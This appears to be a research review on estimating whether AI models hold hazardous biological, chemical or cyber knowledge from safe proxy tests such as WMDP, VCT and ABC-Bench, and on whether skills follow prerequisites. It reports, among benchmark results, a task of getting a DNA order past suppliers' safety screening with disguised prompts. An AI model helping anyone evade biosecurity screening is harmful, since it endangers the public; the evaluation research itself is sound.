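Models with stronger general reasoning had more of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Ai2 counted not giving the dangerous answer as success, and this score had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. The result is suggestive, but the reasoning estimates were based partly on WMDP answers, so hazardous knowledge wasn't predicted from safe questions alone.

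### New questions and new skills

A pupil who has solved nineteen of twenty long-division problems will probably solve the next one. It is much harder to predict whether the pupil can do long division from a test that contains none. An evaluator would have to make this harder kind of prediction about a hazardous skill that nobody is allowed to test.

None of these studies isolated that harder task. The DINA study of competition mathematics and the accounting study didn't predict any held-back answers. *Beyond Scores* held back questions, but usually kept others with the same ability labels. Some of its 35 abilities are missing from at least one benchmark, so a few of its predictions from one benchmark to another may have involved an ability that the first didn't measure. The paper doesn't report those cases separately.

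Zhou and colleagues went further by withholding every answer to a whole benchmark, but the other benchmarks still supplied questions rated on the same broad scales. A high rating for knowledge of the natural sciences is weak evidence that a language model knows one particular procedure. A random forest also can't extend a trend beyond its training data, so for a demand higher than any in that data, it gives much the same prediction as for the highest one there.

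Krumdick and colleagues came closest to inferring a hidden capability in a different way, by estimating a new language model's unknown score on an entire task. But earlier models had already answered that task's questions, so to use the method for a hazardous skill, someone would first have to test earlier models on that skill directly.

Researchers could easily set up the harder task with school arithmetic. They would remove every long-division problem for every language model, estimate each model's mastery of long division from the remaining answers, and compare the estimates with the removed answers. With DINA, the estimates for language models that had mastered every prerequisite would again only repeat the prior, so the experiment would mostly test how good that prior was.

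## Do language models master the prerequisites first?

An evaluator can infer that a model lacks a skill from a missing prerequisite only if language models never have a skill without its prerequisites. To infer that a model has a skill because it has all the prerequisites, the evaluator must assume that it can combine them. Researchers have tested both assumptions on harmless material, mostly school mathematics, word tasks and simple facts. The results give limited support to the first assumption and less to the second.

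### Solving a hard question and failing an easy one

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan compared eight language models with 18,066 students on 4,118 mathematics questions taken from practice logs. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, labeled each question with concepts from New York State's school standards, which also list each concept's prerequisites. Question A counts as a prerequisite of question B if every concept in A is a prerequisite of some concept in B. The average question has 16.4 prerequisite questions.

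Under the closure rule, a learner who solves a question should also solve all of its prerequisites. The study measures how nearly this holds with the *prerequisite satisfaction ratio*. For a question q that the learner solved,

PSR(q) = (prerequisites of q that the learner also solved) / (all prerequisites of q).

Suppose a long-division problem has four prerequisite problems, two in subtraction and two in multiplication. A pupil who solves it and three of the four prerequisites has a ratio of 3/4 for that problem. The pupil also solves a multiplication problem and its only prerequisite, an addition problem, so the ratio for that problem is 1. The average of the two ratios is 0.875. Pooling the prerequisites gives 4 out of 5, or 0.8. One of the two problems, or 50 percent, has a perfect ratio.

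Students had a perfect ratio on 72.7 percent of the questions they solved, and the best model on 48.16 percent. But an evaluator needs the probability in the other direction: if a learner fails a prerequisite, how likely is it to solve the question that depends on it? Bayes' rule gives a rough answer,

(1 − pooled ratio) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy),

if we assume that both questions are about as hard as the average one. The last column of the table shows the result.

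| Learner | Accuracy | Pooled ratio | Perfect ratio | Chance of solving the dependent question after failing a prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 0.936 | 72.7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 0.939 | 48.2% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 0.862 | 28.0% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 0.849 | 31.1% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 0.828 | 27.3% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 0.638 | 12.7% | 46% |

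Failing one prerequisite lowers a student's chance of solving the dependent question from 80 to about 25 percent, but lowers Claude Sonnet 4.6's chance only from 84 to about 79 percent. If these figures are even roughly right, a wrong answer on a single prerequisite is far less useful for predicting whether the stronger models can solve the dependent question than it is for students, and is almost no evidence that the models can't.

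### How much of the gap is real

The ratio would rise with accuracy even if prerequisites played no part. A learner who got a random 90 percent of questions right would have a ratio of about 0.9. Cui, Do and Sachan acknowledge this, and point out that the students reached a high ratio with only moderate accuracy. The students' pooled ratio is 14 points above their accuracy, while Qwen3-Next-80B's is 1.4 points above and Claude's is 0.9. So accuracy doesn't explain the gap between the students and the models, and if anything it makes the stronger models look more orderly than they are.

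The concept labels are a bigger worry. When the researchers checked 400 of them by hand, only 317, or 79.3 percent, were right. This seems to be about normal for machine labeling: in *SkillEval*, human annotators accepted 83.6 percent of the links between questions and skills. In one doubtful case, GPT-4.1-mini applied the label "measuring length with equal units" to a question about planting a tree every 4 meters along a 24-meter road, with no tree at either end. A learner who divides 24 by 4 but forgets about the ends would get the question wrong and seem to lack a basic idea about length.

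To see how much such errors matter, the researchers repeated the analysis on the questions with correct labels. The share of perfect ratios rose to 81.6 percent for students and 55.7 percent for the best model, so the gap stayed at about 25 points. Both figures rose partly because these questions have fewer prerequisites, 7.7 on average, which leaves fewer chances to fail one.

That same effect casts doubt on the human figure. The models attempted all 4,118 questions, but probably no student in a practice log did. Cui, Do and Sachan don't explain how they counted prerequisites that a student never tried. If they left them out, students had fewer prerequisites to satisfy than the models. A learner who solves each prerequisite 94 percent of the time, with independent errors, has a 73 percent chance of solving all of them if there are five, but only 37 percent if there are sixteen. Qwen3-Next-80B's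 pooled ratio was slightly higher than the students', yet its share of perfect ratios was 24 points lower, as we would expect if the students had shorter lists. Comparing 72.7 with 48.16 percent therefore probably exaggerates the difference. The pooled ratios are better evidence, but both measures use students who mostly practiced what their lessons had prepared them for.

The study also included none of the leading models of late 2026, and several of those it tested were small models from 2023 to 2025. A model that answered 99 percent of these questions correctly would satisfy all the prerequisites in a set of 16 about 85 percent of the time through accuracy alone. Repeating the study with newer models could therefore produce much better ratios without any change in how their skills depend on one another.

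It is also odd that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16 percent of a set of school mathematics questions. Some of those failures may come from translation, faulty answer keys or the format of the answer. Such failures would be spread roughly at random across the questions and push the ratio down toward accuracy, which is where Claude's ratio is. If so, the model had the prerequisite skills but missed particular questions. That is easier for an evaluator to deal with than a model that has advanced skills but no basic ones, because such errors average out over several different questions.

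An older study makes slips easier to recognize because its harder questions contain the easier ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built a benchmark called ConsisEval from such pairs. One easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. Their consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easier question given that it solves the harder one:

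P(easy | hard) = Σ P(easyᵢ) P(hardᵢ) / Σ P(hardᵢ),

where the sums run over the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, averaging 92.2 percent across mathematics, coding and following instructions. Stronger models usually scored higher, with some exceptions.

In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo solved 96.8 percent of the easy questions whose harder versions it had solved, and 96.2 percent of easy questions overall. The reported figures also imply that when it failed an easy question, it still had about a 78 percent chance of solving the harder one, compared with 93 percent overall. If it could count the windows in the harder question, it almost certainly knew the steps for counting the bedrooms in the easy one. Yang and colleagues traced such failures to irrelevant information and misread questions, among other causes. These models are long outdated, but the difficulty for evaluators has probably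 grown, because as models lack fewer skills, more of their remaining failures are slips rather than signs of a missing skill.

### Examples, overlap and human difficulty

Cui, Do and Sachan also tested whether showing a model the prerequisites would help. Before each of 1,417 questions, they gave the model three solved examples, which were either prerequisites, questions on the same concept, questions with similar wording or random questions. They argued that if models organize mathematics as students do, prerequisites should help more than the other examples.

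Giving the models prerequisite questions as examples made little difference to accuracy. Compared with no examples, it changed accuracy by −0.56 points for Qwen2.5-7B, +0.70 for Qwen2.5-32B and +0.50 for Qwen3-Next-80B, or between seven and ten questions each. Examples that were similar to the test question or on the same concept helped most, and random ones often did as well as prerequisites. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that examples of simple tasks can even make models worse at tasks that combine them.

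This is weak evidence against prerequisites, though. A pupil who can already subtract won't get better at long division by looking at three solved subtraction problems, even though long division requires subtraction. The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had used only questions whose prerequisites the model had failed.

The researchers then asked whether models share an order of their own. If they do, a stronger model should solve nearly everything that a weaker one solves. The researchers measured overlap as the share of the weaker model's solved questions that the stronger one also solved, rescaled so that 0 means no more than chance and 1 means all of them. The overlap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini was 0.38. GPT-4.1-mini solved about 91 percent of the questions that Claude solved, compared with the 85 percent expected by chance. Open models overlapped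 more with one another, which the researchers attribute to shared training data.

The overlap was nearly perfect among students, but comparing them with the models isn't fair. The researchers divided students into three large groups by ability and counted a question as known if more than half of a group's answers to it were right. Averaging over thousands of students removes the peculiarities of each one. The models were compared individually, and two individual students might overlap much less than the groups did.

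Separate evidence suggests that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) used 58 *New York Times* word puzzles with data on how many of 10,000 people had found each word. The correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.28 to 0.42. Between 83 and 91 percent of people found "data", "loll" and "acai", while 94 to 98 percent of the model configurations missed them. Spelling puzzles are an awkward test for language models, which process text in chunks instead of letters. Difficulty is also different from dependence, since long division would require subtraction even for a learner who found subtraction harder than long division. Still, an evaluator who orders skills by how hard people find them would be relying on a weak correlation.

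### The order in which skills appear during training

Another way to test for prerequisites is to watch a model learn. Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 91 short tasks to checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or capitalizing a letter. The other 38 were composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers built the composites themselves, so they didn't need to infer the components from a school curriculum.

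The researchers counted a task as having *emerged* at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold (80 percent in the main analysis). They then ranked the tasks in each model by order of emergence and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, even though the models came from different developers and had different training data. Copying emerged early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally the harder reasoning tasks and many of the composite tasks.

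Liu, Sun and colleagues list nine models, which make 36 pairs, but report 45 correlations. The extra nine all involve a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B. Leaving it out raises the average correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82.

The choice of threshold matters much more. When the researchers instead counted a task as emerging once a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. At 80 percent of the model's best, the average was 0.50. They attribute the drop to weak models, which can reach half of a very low best score early in training without being able to do the task. That seems reasonable, and a fixed threshold is also closer to what an evaluator means by mastery. But the lower correlations narrow the finding to agreement on when tasks become doable, since models agree much less on when each task starts to improve.

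A shared order also doesn't prove that some tasks are prerequisites for others, since easy tasks would pass 80 percent before hard ones in every model even if no task depended on another. Comparing composite tasks with their own components gives better evidence. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. It emerged before one of them in 19 cases and before both in 3, a violation rate of 29 percent. The total of 76 cases is hard to reconcile with the 38 composite tasks. The true violation rate could be higher, because a composite that emerged at the same checkpoint as its components counted as in order, and such ties are likely with only about 20 checkpoints per model.

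However, some violations may come from how the researchers posed the tasks. All three cases in which a composite came before both components involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task can ask for the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word after changing it in some way. The simple version may therefore not have been easier than the composites.

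Liu, Sun and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite would change over training, without using its scores. They first extracted a *function vector* for each task, a list of numbers that summarizes the model's internal activity while it does the task correctly. They then predicted each composite's learning curve from the curves of other tasks with similar vectors. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.105 on average when the other tasks included both simple tasks and composites, and by 0.240 when they included only simple tasks.

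The simple tasks still predicted the shape of the curve fairly well. The average R² for each model, which here measures whether predicted and real curves rise and fall together, fell for most models but rose for two. Predictions of the level of accuracy got worse. The simple tasks could often be used to predict when a composite would start to improve, but not how good the model would become at it. An error of 24 points in accuracy would make it hard to tell whether a model was above or below a safety threshold.

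The method also can't be put to its most tempting use, which is detecting a hazardous skill without asking the model for hazardous answers. To get the function vector for a composite task, the researchers had to give the model that task and keep the prompts it answered correctly.

### Why both findings can be right

The training study and the comparison with students can both be right, even though the first appears to support prerequisites and the second appears to undermine them. Liu, Sun and colleagues compared average accuracy on whole tasks while the models were learning, whereas Cui, Do and Sachan compared individual questions in finished models. A model can therefore learn skills in perfect order and still have many imperfect ratios.

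Suppose a model passes 80 percent on addition early in training and on multiplication later, as the prerequisite graph predicts, and ends at 90 percent on both. Suppose also that each multiplication problem has eight addition problems as prerequisites. If the model's errors are independent, it will have solved all eight prerequisites for only 43 percent (0.9⁸) of the multiplication problems it solves. The other 57 percent will violate closure, even though the model learned addition first.

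Violations can also arise because a model doesn't need the intermediate step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied two-step questions, such as identifying a film's director and then the director's birth year. They looked inside a small Llama model for signs of the intermediate answer when it answered correctly. They could see the English opposite appear first when the model had to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish. But they found no sign of the director when it gave the birth year of a film's director, so it seems to have gone directly from film to year. Their method could miss an intermediate answer that the model stores in another form, though a second method gave similar results.

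Khandelwal and Pavlick only looked at cases where the model could do both steps, so in their examples it could also name the director when asked. But a model that can go directly from film to year doesn't have to know the director, so failing to name the director wouldn't rule out knowing the year. In the terms used for school arithmetic, "knowing the year" is a result, not a method, and knowing the director is not a logical prerequisite for it.

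A model that fails one subtraction problem may have slipped, but one that fails nearly all of fifty varied subtraction problems, asked in several formats, probably can't subtract. The training study gives some reason to expect that such a model can't do long division either, but this inference can fail. In the 22 cases that violated the order, the model passed 80 percent on a composite while it was below 80 percent on at least one component, so an evaluator who ruled out the composite at that checkpoint would have been wrong.

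### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Ruling in a capability requires the opposite inference, from the parts to the whole. Research on language models measures how often this inference fails with the *compositionality gap*, the share of cases in which a model gets the whole wrong among those where it gets every part right. On four two-step tasks with 100 examples each, Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. For two DeepSeek models, reasoning reduced the gap from 41 to 31 percent. Size also helped, but with diminishing returns. The gap for Llama 3 fell from 72 percent at 1 billion parameters to 39 percent at 405 billion, with no improvement between the 70-billion model and the largest one trained to follow instructions.

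Part of such a gap may come from unreliable knowledge of the parts. A model that gives a date correctly once may get it wrong within a longer question. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a fact as known only if the model answered it correctly in several wordings, and also required it to answer each sub-question on its own. Three small models all gave stable answers to 88 to 90 percent of single questions about the facts. On questions that combined two known facts, such as which of two events came first, one model failed none, another 12 percent and the third 47 percent. Each of these failure rates comes from only 17 to 25 questions, so they are imprecise, but the difference between 0 and 47 percent is too large to attribute to chance alone.

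The prior in a diagnostic model sets the share of learners with all the prerequisites who also have the capability that depends on them. If that share can vary from about half to all among language models with nearly the same knowledge, an evaluator can't safely apply one model's share to another. Yu and colleagues link the difference to training. The model that failed none was trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, and the one that failed 47 percent was trained to imitate written reasoning. The two also started from different base models, so training may not be the only cause.

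All the models did worse on longer chains. With six facts to combine, every model that knew enough of the facts failed at least 67 percent of the time. Letting the models write out their reasoning reduced failures by a factor of three to five, which means that much of the problem came from doing the whole calculation at once.

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model break 354 mathematics problems into steps. They tested six models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, on each step separately, and then on the full problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the list plus the correct answer to each step. For 33 to 48 percent of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve each step separately but never solved the full problem under any of these three conditions. The range was 24 to 37 percent after the researchers removed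 likely grading errors.

Those percentages apply only to problems that Wang, Ma and colleagues chose because a small Qwen model could solve them step by step but not as a whole, so a high failure rate was to be expected, at least for similar models. They also left out the last step, which combines the others, because its answer would give away the solution, and some of their lists lacked a connecting step too. A model could therefore pass every step they tested and still lack one that the problem requires. When the researchers gave another small model all the intermediate answers for 18 problems they had classified as real failures to combine steps, it solved 16 of them at least once.

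In one clear failure, though, the model solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times, even when given the answers to both steps. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the same problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

Newer models have the same kind of trouble on other tasks. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026) reports that frontier models usually judge single statements correctly but often fail to pick out the complete set of correct options when the options combine several statements. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in software agents, describes agents that carry out most steps correctly and still fail the task. This is partly because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 36 percent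 of the time. The review suggests that real success rates fall even faster, because agents are often bad at noticing and undoing early mistakes.

It is therefore risky to infer that a model has a whole skill because it has the parts, but it is also risky to assume that it doesn't. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows why in an artificial but well-controlled experiment. The researchers taught frozen language models simple skills, such as shifting the digits of a number to the left or swapping neighboring digits. They stored each skill as a *soft prompt*, a small block of learned numbers placed in front of the input. When they combined two blocks and asked for both operations at once, average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent. When they asked for one operation and then fed the result back in for the other, average accuracy was between 88.2 and 100 percent.

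Training a skill alongside particular partners raised single-call accuracy to 98.0 and 95.3 percent on two of the models, but accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent when the researchers replaced the partners with newly trained blocks for the same operations. Models don't normally acquire skills as separate blocks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary skills fail to combine. The difference between one call and two applies more generally, and it is consistent with the benefit that Yu and colleagues found from written reasoning. An evaluator who tested only single calls could conclude that a model lacked a skill that a user could get from it with two calls.

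## How are safe questions chosen to stand in for hazardous knowledge?

The choice of safe questions matters a lot because evaluators usually can't check a proxy against the hazardous skill itself. The clearest published account of such a choice concerns the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 four-choice questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, reports that 1,273 of the questions cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry.

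The writers started from a threat model for each subject, an account of how somebody might use an AI model to cause harm. They then wrote questions about what such a person would need to know, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

### Precursors, neighbors and components

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, and the highest is material too dangerous to publish. WMDP's questions come from the middle level. The question writers looked for knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it, or a component of it.

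Suppose long division were the dangerous skill. Short division would be a precursor, because pupils usually learn it on the way to long division. Long multiplication would be a neighbor, because it is a similar topic that schools teach at about the same age, but neither skill requires the other. Subtraction would be a component, because the standard method of long division includes it.

Of the three, a component is the clearest case of a strict prerequisite, because only a component is by definition part of the target skill. A precursor may be a strict prerequisite, or it may only be customary to learn it first, as with short division. Li and colleagues expect that removing a precursor from a model would also remove a large part of the later knowledge, but not all of it. A neighbor is not a prerequisite, so failing a question about it is evidence only because people who know one topic tend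 to know the other.

Even component knowledge may be unnecessary if someone can get the result ready-made. Li and colleagues point out that finding a weakness in a computer system and writing code to exploit it can take great skill, but once an expert has packaged the result in a tool, much less skilled people can use it.

The published breakdown of WMDP sorts the questions by topic, not by their relation to the hazard. A wrong answer could therefore mean that a model lacks a necessary component, or only that it doesn't know a neighboring fact. Some questions are also far from any hazard. An earlier version of the benchmark classed 130 of its 412 chemistry questions as general knowledge. Li and colleagues used something like prerequisite reasoning to choose the questions, but the score is the percentage of right answers.

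### Taking out the sensitive questions

To keep the benchmark from helping attackers, Li and colleagues asked experts to flag any question they judged sensitive, and immediately dropped every flagged question. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Lawyers then helped assess whether publication would comply with U.S. export controls.

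This filtering makes the benchmark safer to publish but a worse measure of hazardous knowledge. Experts are likely to flag the questions closest to that knowledge, so the public set lacks the evidence an evaluator would most like to have. This matters less if models that know the public material also know the withheld material.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues checked this once, using 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive. They tested models on these questions before and after *unlearning*, a procedure that removes selected knowledge from a model. An earlier version of the paper reports the check for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, while the revised version names only Zephyr-7B and uses a newer unlearning procedure.

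The earlier procedure cut Zephyr's score on the public biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and Yi's from 76.3 to 30.9 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. Both before and after the procedure, each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

The check is valuable because it tests the hazardous knowledge directly, which almost nobody does in public. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the scores would probably not have matched in all four cases. But 122 questions give only a rough measurement. A model with a true success rate of 65 percent would score between about 57 and 74 percent on most sets of that size, so the check could easily miss a modest difference between public and withheld knowledge.

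The four cases also cover only two levels of knowledge, since the models knew a good deal before unlearning and were close to guessing afterwards. Two models can't show whether the public score would rank many models correctly, especially strong models with similar scores. The fall in scores after unlearning is also weaker evidence than it seems. For the earlier procedure, the researchers collected the scientific papers that the writers had used for the biology questions and trained the models to lose what was in them. If the withheld questions drew on the same papers, the procedure would have removed both kinds of knowledge directly, even if neither depended on the other.

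Nobody repeated the check for chemistry or cybersecurity, where the relation between public and withheld knowledge may differ. Even in biology, both sets of questions came from the same project. The check shows that less sensitive questions can predict the answers to more sensitive ones, but not that either set predicts what somebody could do with a model's help.

Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The experiments on combining skills support the second claim.

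### Tests of practical skill

Later proxies are meant to resemble laboratory work more closely. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organization, helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, and 221 include an image. The test-taker has to say what went wrong or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test drawn from more than 500 problems that 68 virologists contributed from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the problems without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining questions cover standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work, and SecureBio says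 the test doesn't measure hazard as such. Most of the questions are about what WMDP would call precursors or components, but SecureBio doesn't label them that way.

Expert virologists averaged only 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialties. Models passed the median expert in early 2024. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52.0 percent on VCT, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. The table shows its results on this and three related tests.

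| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods essential to any molecular biology laboratory | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on a few high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that few experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

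GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two World Class Bio questions. It also scored higher on the pathogen test than on the test of ordinary methods, which are further from the hazard. That doesn't mean it is better at the hazardous work, because the pathogen questions may be easier, and without a common scale of difficulty the two scores can't be compared directly.

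Unlike VCT, which only tests answers to questions, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave models software tools and three tasks to complete: designing DNA fragments that fit together, writing a program for a laboratory robot, and getting a DNA order past the safety screening that suppliers use. A computer graded the results and gave partial credit. For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists with a doctorate or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming, and gave them up to five hours for each task.

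| | DNA fragments | Laboratory robot | Evading screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | 0.90 | Refused all |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 | Refused all |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The expert scores probably understate the experts' ability because all three tasks required code. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, and several of the experts made programming mistakes. Each score also comes from only 9 to 13 people. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that the screening task may be the most relevant comparison for biosecurity, because it depends more on biological creativity and humans were most competitive on it.

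Models refuse that task most often. Four of the eight models refused all or nearly all of it, so they have no usable score. The researchers had worded the prompt to hide its purpose, but the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models detected it anyway. Refusals were much less common on the robot task, which is ordinary laboratory work. A proxy closer to the hazard is more relevant but also more likely to trigger the refusals that proxies are meant to avoid.

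Scores also depend on how evaluators treat refusals. Liu and colleagues exclude refused attempts, so a model's score may be based on only a few attempts. Counting refusals as failures would be no better, because a model can refuse and still submit a partly correct answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually did this when it declined the screening task.

For the robot task, Liu and colleagues took the unusual step of checking the proxy against real laboratory work. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit and photographs of a robot. A human assistant ran the programs the model wrote and passed back any error messages until each program ran. All three experiments produced the intended harmless DNA, a better success rate than the model had in simulation, so the proxy score underestimated its skill. The researchers think the model did worse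 in simulation because it didn't always check its own work there.

### When every model passes

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so highly that it can no longer tell them apart. Item response theory shows why this happens. In the version with two parameters for each question, the amount of information that one answer provides about a test-taker's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the test-taker's chance of answering correctly and a is the question's discrimination. With a equal to 1.5, the information is 0.56 when P is 50 percent but only 0.04 when P is 98 percent. An evaluator would need about thirteen such easy questions to learn as much as from one question at the right level.

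WMDP reached this point some time ago. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored around 87 percent, compared with 60 percent for human experts. On ABC-Bench, the strongest models are close to saturating the robot and fragment tasks, but not the screening task.

VCT is harder to classify. A score of 52 percent leaves plenty of room for models to improve, so the test can still separate them. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have beaten every expert who took it, so the human baseline can't measure how much newer models improve. The true ceiling may also be below 100 percent, because SecureBio found a few questions on which models' answers consistently differ from the answer key. The key records what a few virologists agreed on, and as models overtake individual experts, it becomes harder to tell whether the models or the key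 are wrong.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), applied item response theory to biology benchmarks and found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, while a harder group still distinguishes the leading models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would understate that progress because it includes questions that every model already passes.

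A saturated test also can't rule out the target skill in any leading model, because none of them fails it.

### Whether some proxies are much better than others

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared the three public benchmarks that AI companies then used most often for biological risk. They argue that VCT is much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, a test of general biology research skills. VCT tests practical know-how that is hard to find in print, while many WMDP questions seem to them more like a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the test's writers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that this resembles real troubleshooting, since an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

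The argument is convincing for strong models, but it depends on which inference the evaluator wants to make. Suppose we count human experts as having the relevant knowledge. They get about 60 percent of WMDP questions right, while a guesser gets 25 percent. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds that a test-taker has expert knowledge by 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4, and a wrong answer multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.5. On VCT, experts get 22 percent. Assuming a guesser gets 3 percent, roughly the chance of guessing correctly when any combination of five options could be the answer, a right answer multiplies the odds by about 7, but a wrong answer lowers them only slightly, by a factor of about 0.8.

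A single right answer on VCT is therefore stronger evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge than one on WMDP, but a single wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because most experts would have got the VCT question wrong too. A very low score across all 322 VCT questions would still be strong evidence that the knowledge is missing, provided that the model was answering as well as it could.

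Another advantage of WMDP is its breadth. Li and colleagues had argued a year earlier that testing a few specific routes to harm can't show that a model is safe across the many others. VCT covers one branch of biology, and a model that did badly on it might still know a lot of chemistry.

Some skeptics think that none of these tests measures the main obstacles for attackers, which they say are physical skill learned only by doing experiments and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg reply that virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They accept that only physical trials could settle the matter. The robot experiment is a small step toward such trials, but it didn't test either obstacle because it took place in a working laboratory with a commercial kit.

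Much like Li and colleagues, Ho and Berg regard a poor result on these benchmarks as a good sign and a strong result as highly ambiguous. They didn't think the tests of mid-2025 provided strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but they supported Anthropic's decision to add protections, because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility. SecureBio is similarly cautious about ABC-Bench, which it says covers only a narrow subset of the capabilities involved.

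### From a score to an estimate of risk

In published risk models, experts estimate how a model's benchmark score affects the chance of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the cyberattack models described earlier. Risk is the product of three quantities: how often people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Researchers first estimate these without AI, then ask experts how each would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score. The experts give a best guess and a range, and a computer draws thousands of values from those ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk.

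A school could do the same for long division. Suppose three teachers estimate the chance that a pupil who scores 90 percent on subtraction can also do long division. Their estimates are 30, 50 and 80 percent, which average 53 percent. The spread shows how much the teachers disagree, but all three could be wrong in the same direction. Giving the pupil more subtraction problems wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the link between the two skills, just as it couldn't settle the prior in a diagnostic model.

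Errors in the links can also build up. If an attack has three steps and the experts overestimate the chance of success at each by half, their estimate for the whole attack will be more than three times the true chance.

Writing the links down is still better than leaving them implicit, because other people can then dispute a particular number. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that would make part of this reasoning public. Companies would name the threat each test is relevant to and say which results, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out. But the standard covers only how well a company reports its reasoning, so a company could meet it with a threshold that is too high or too low.

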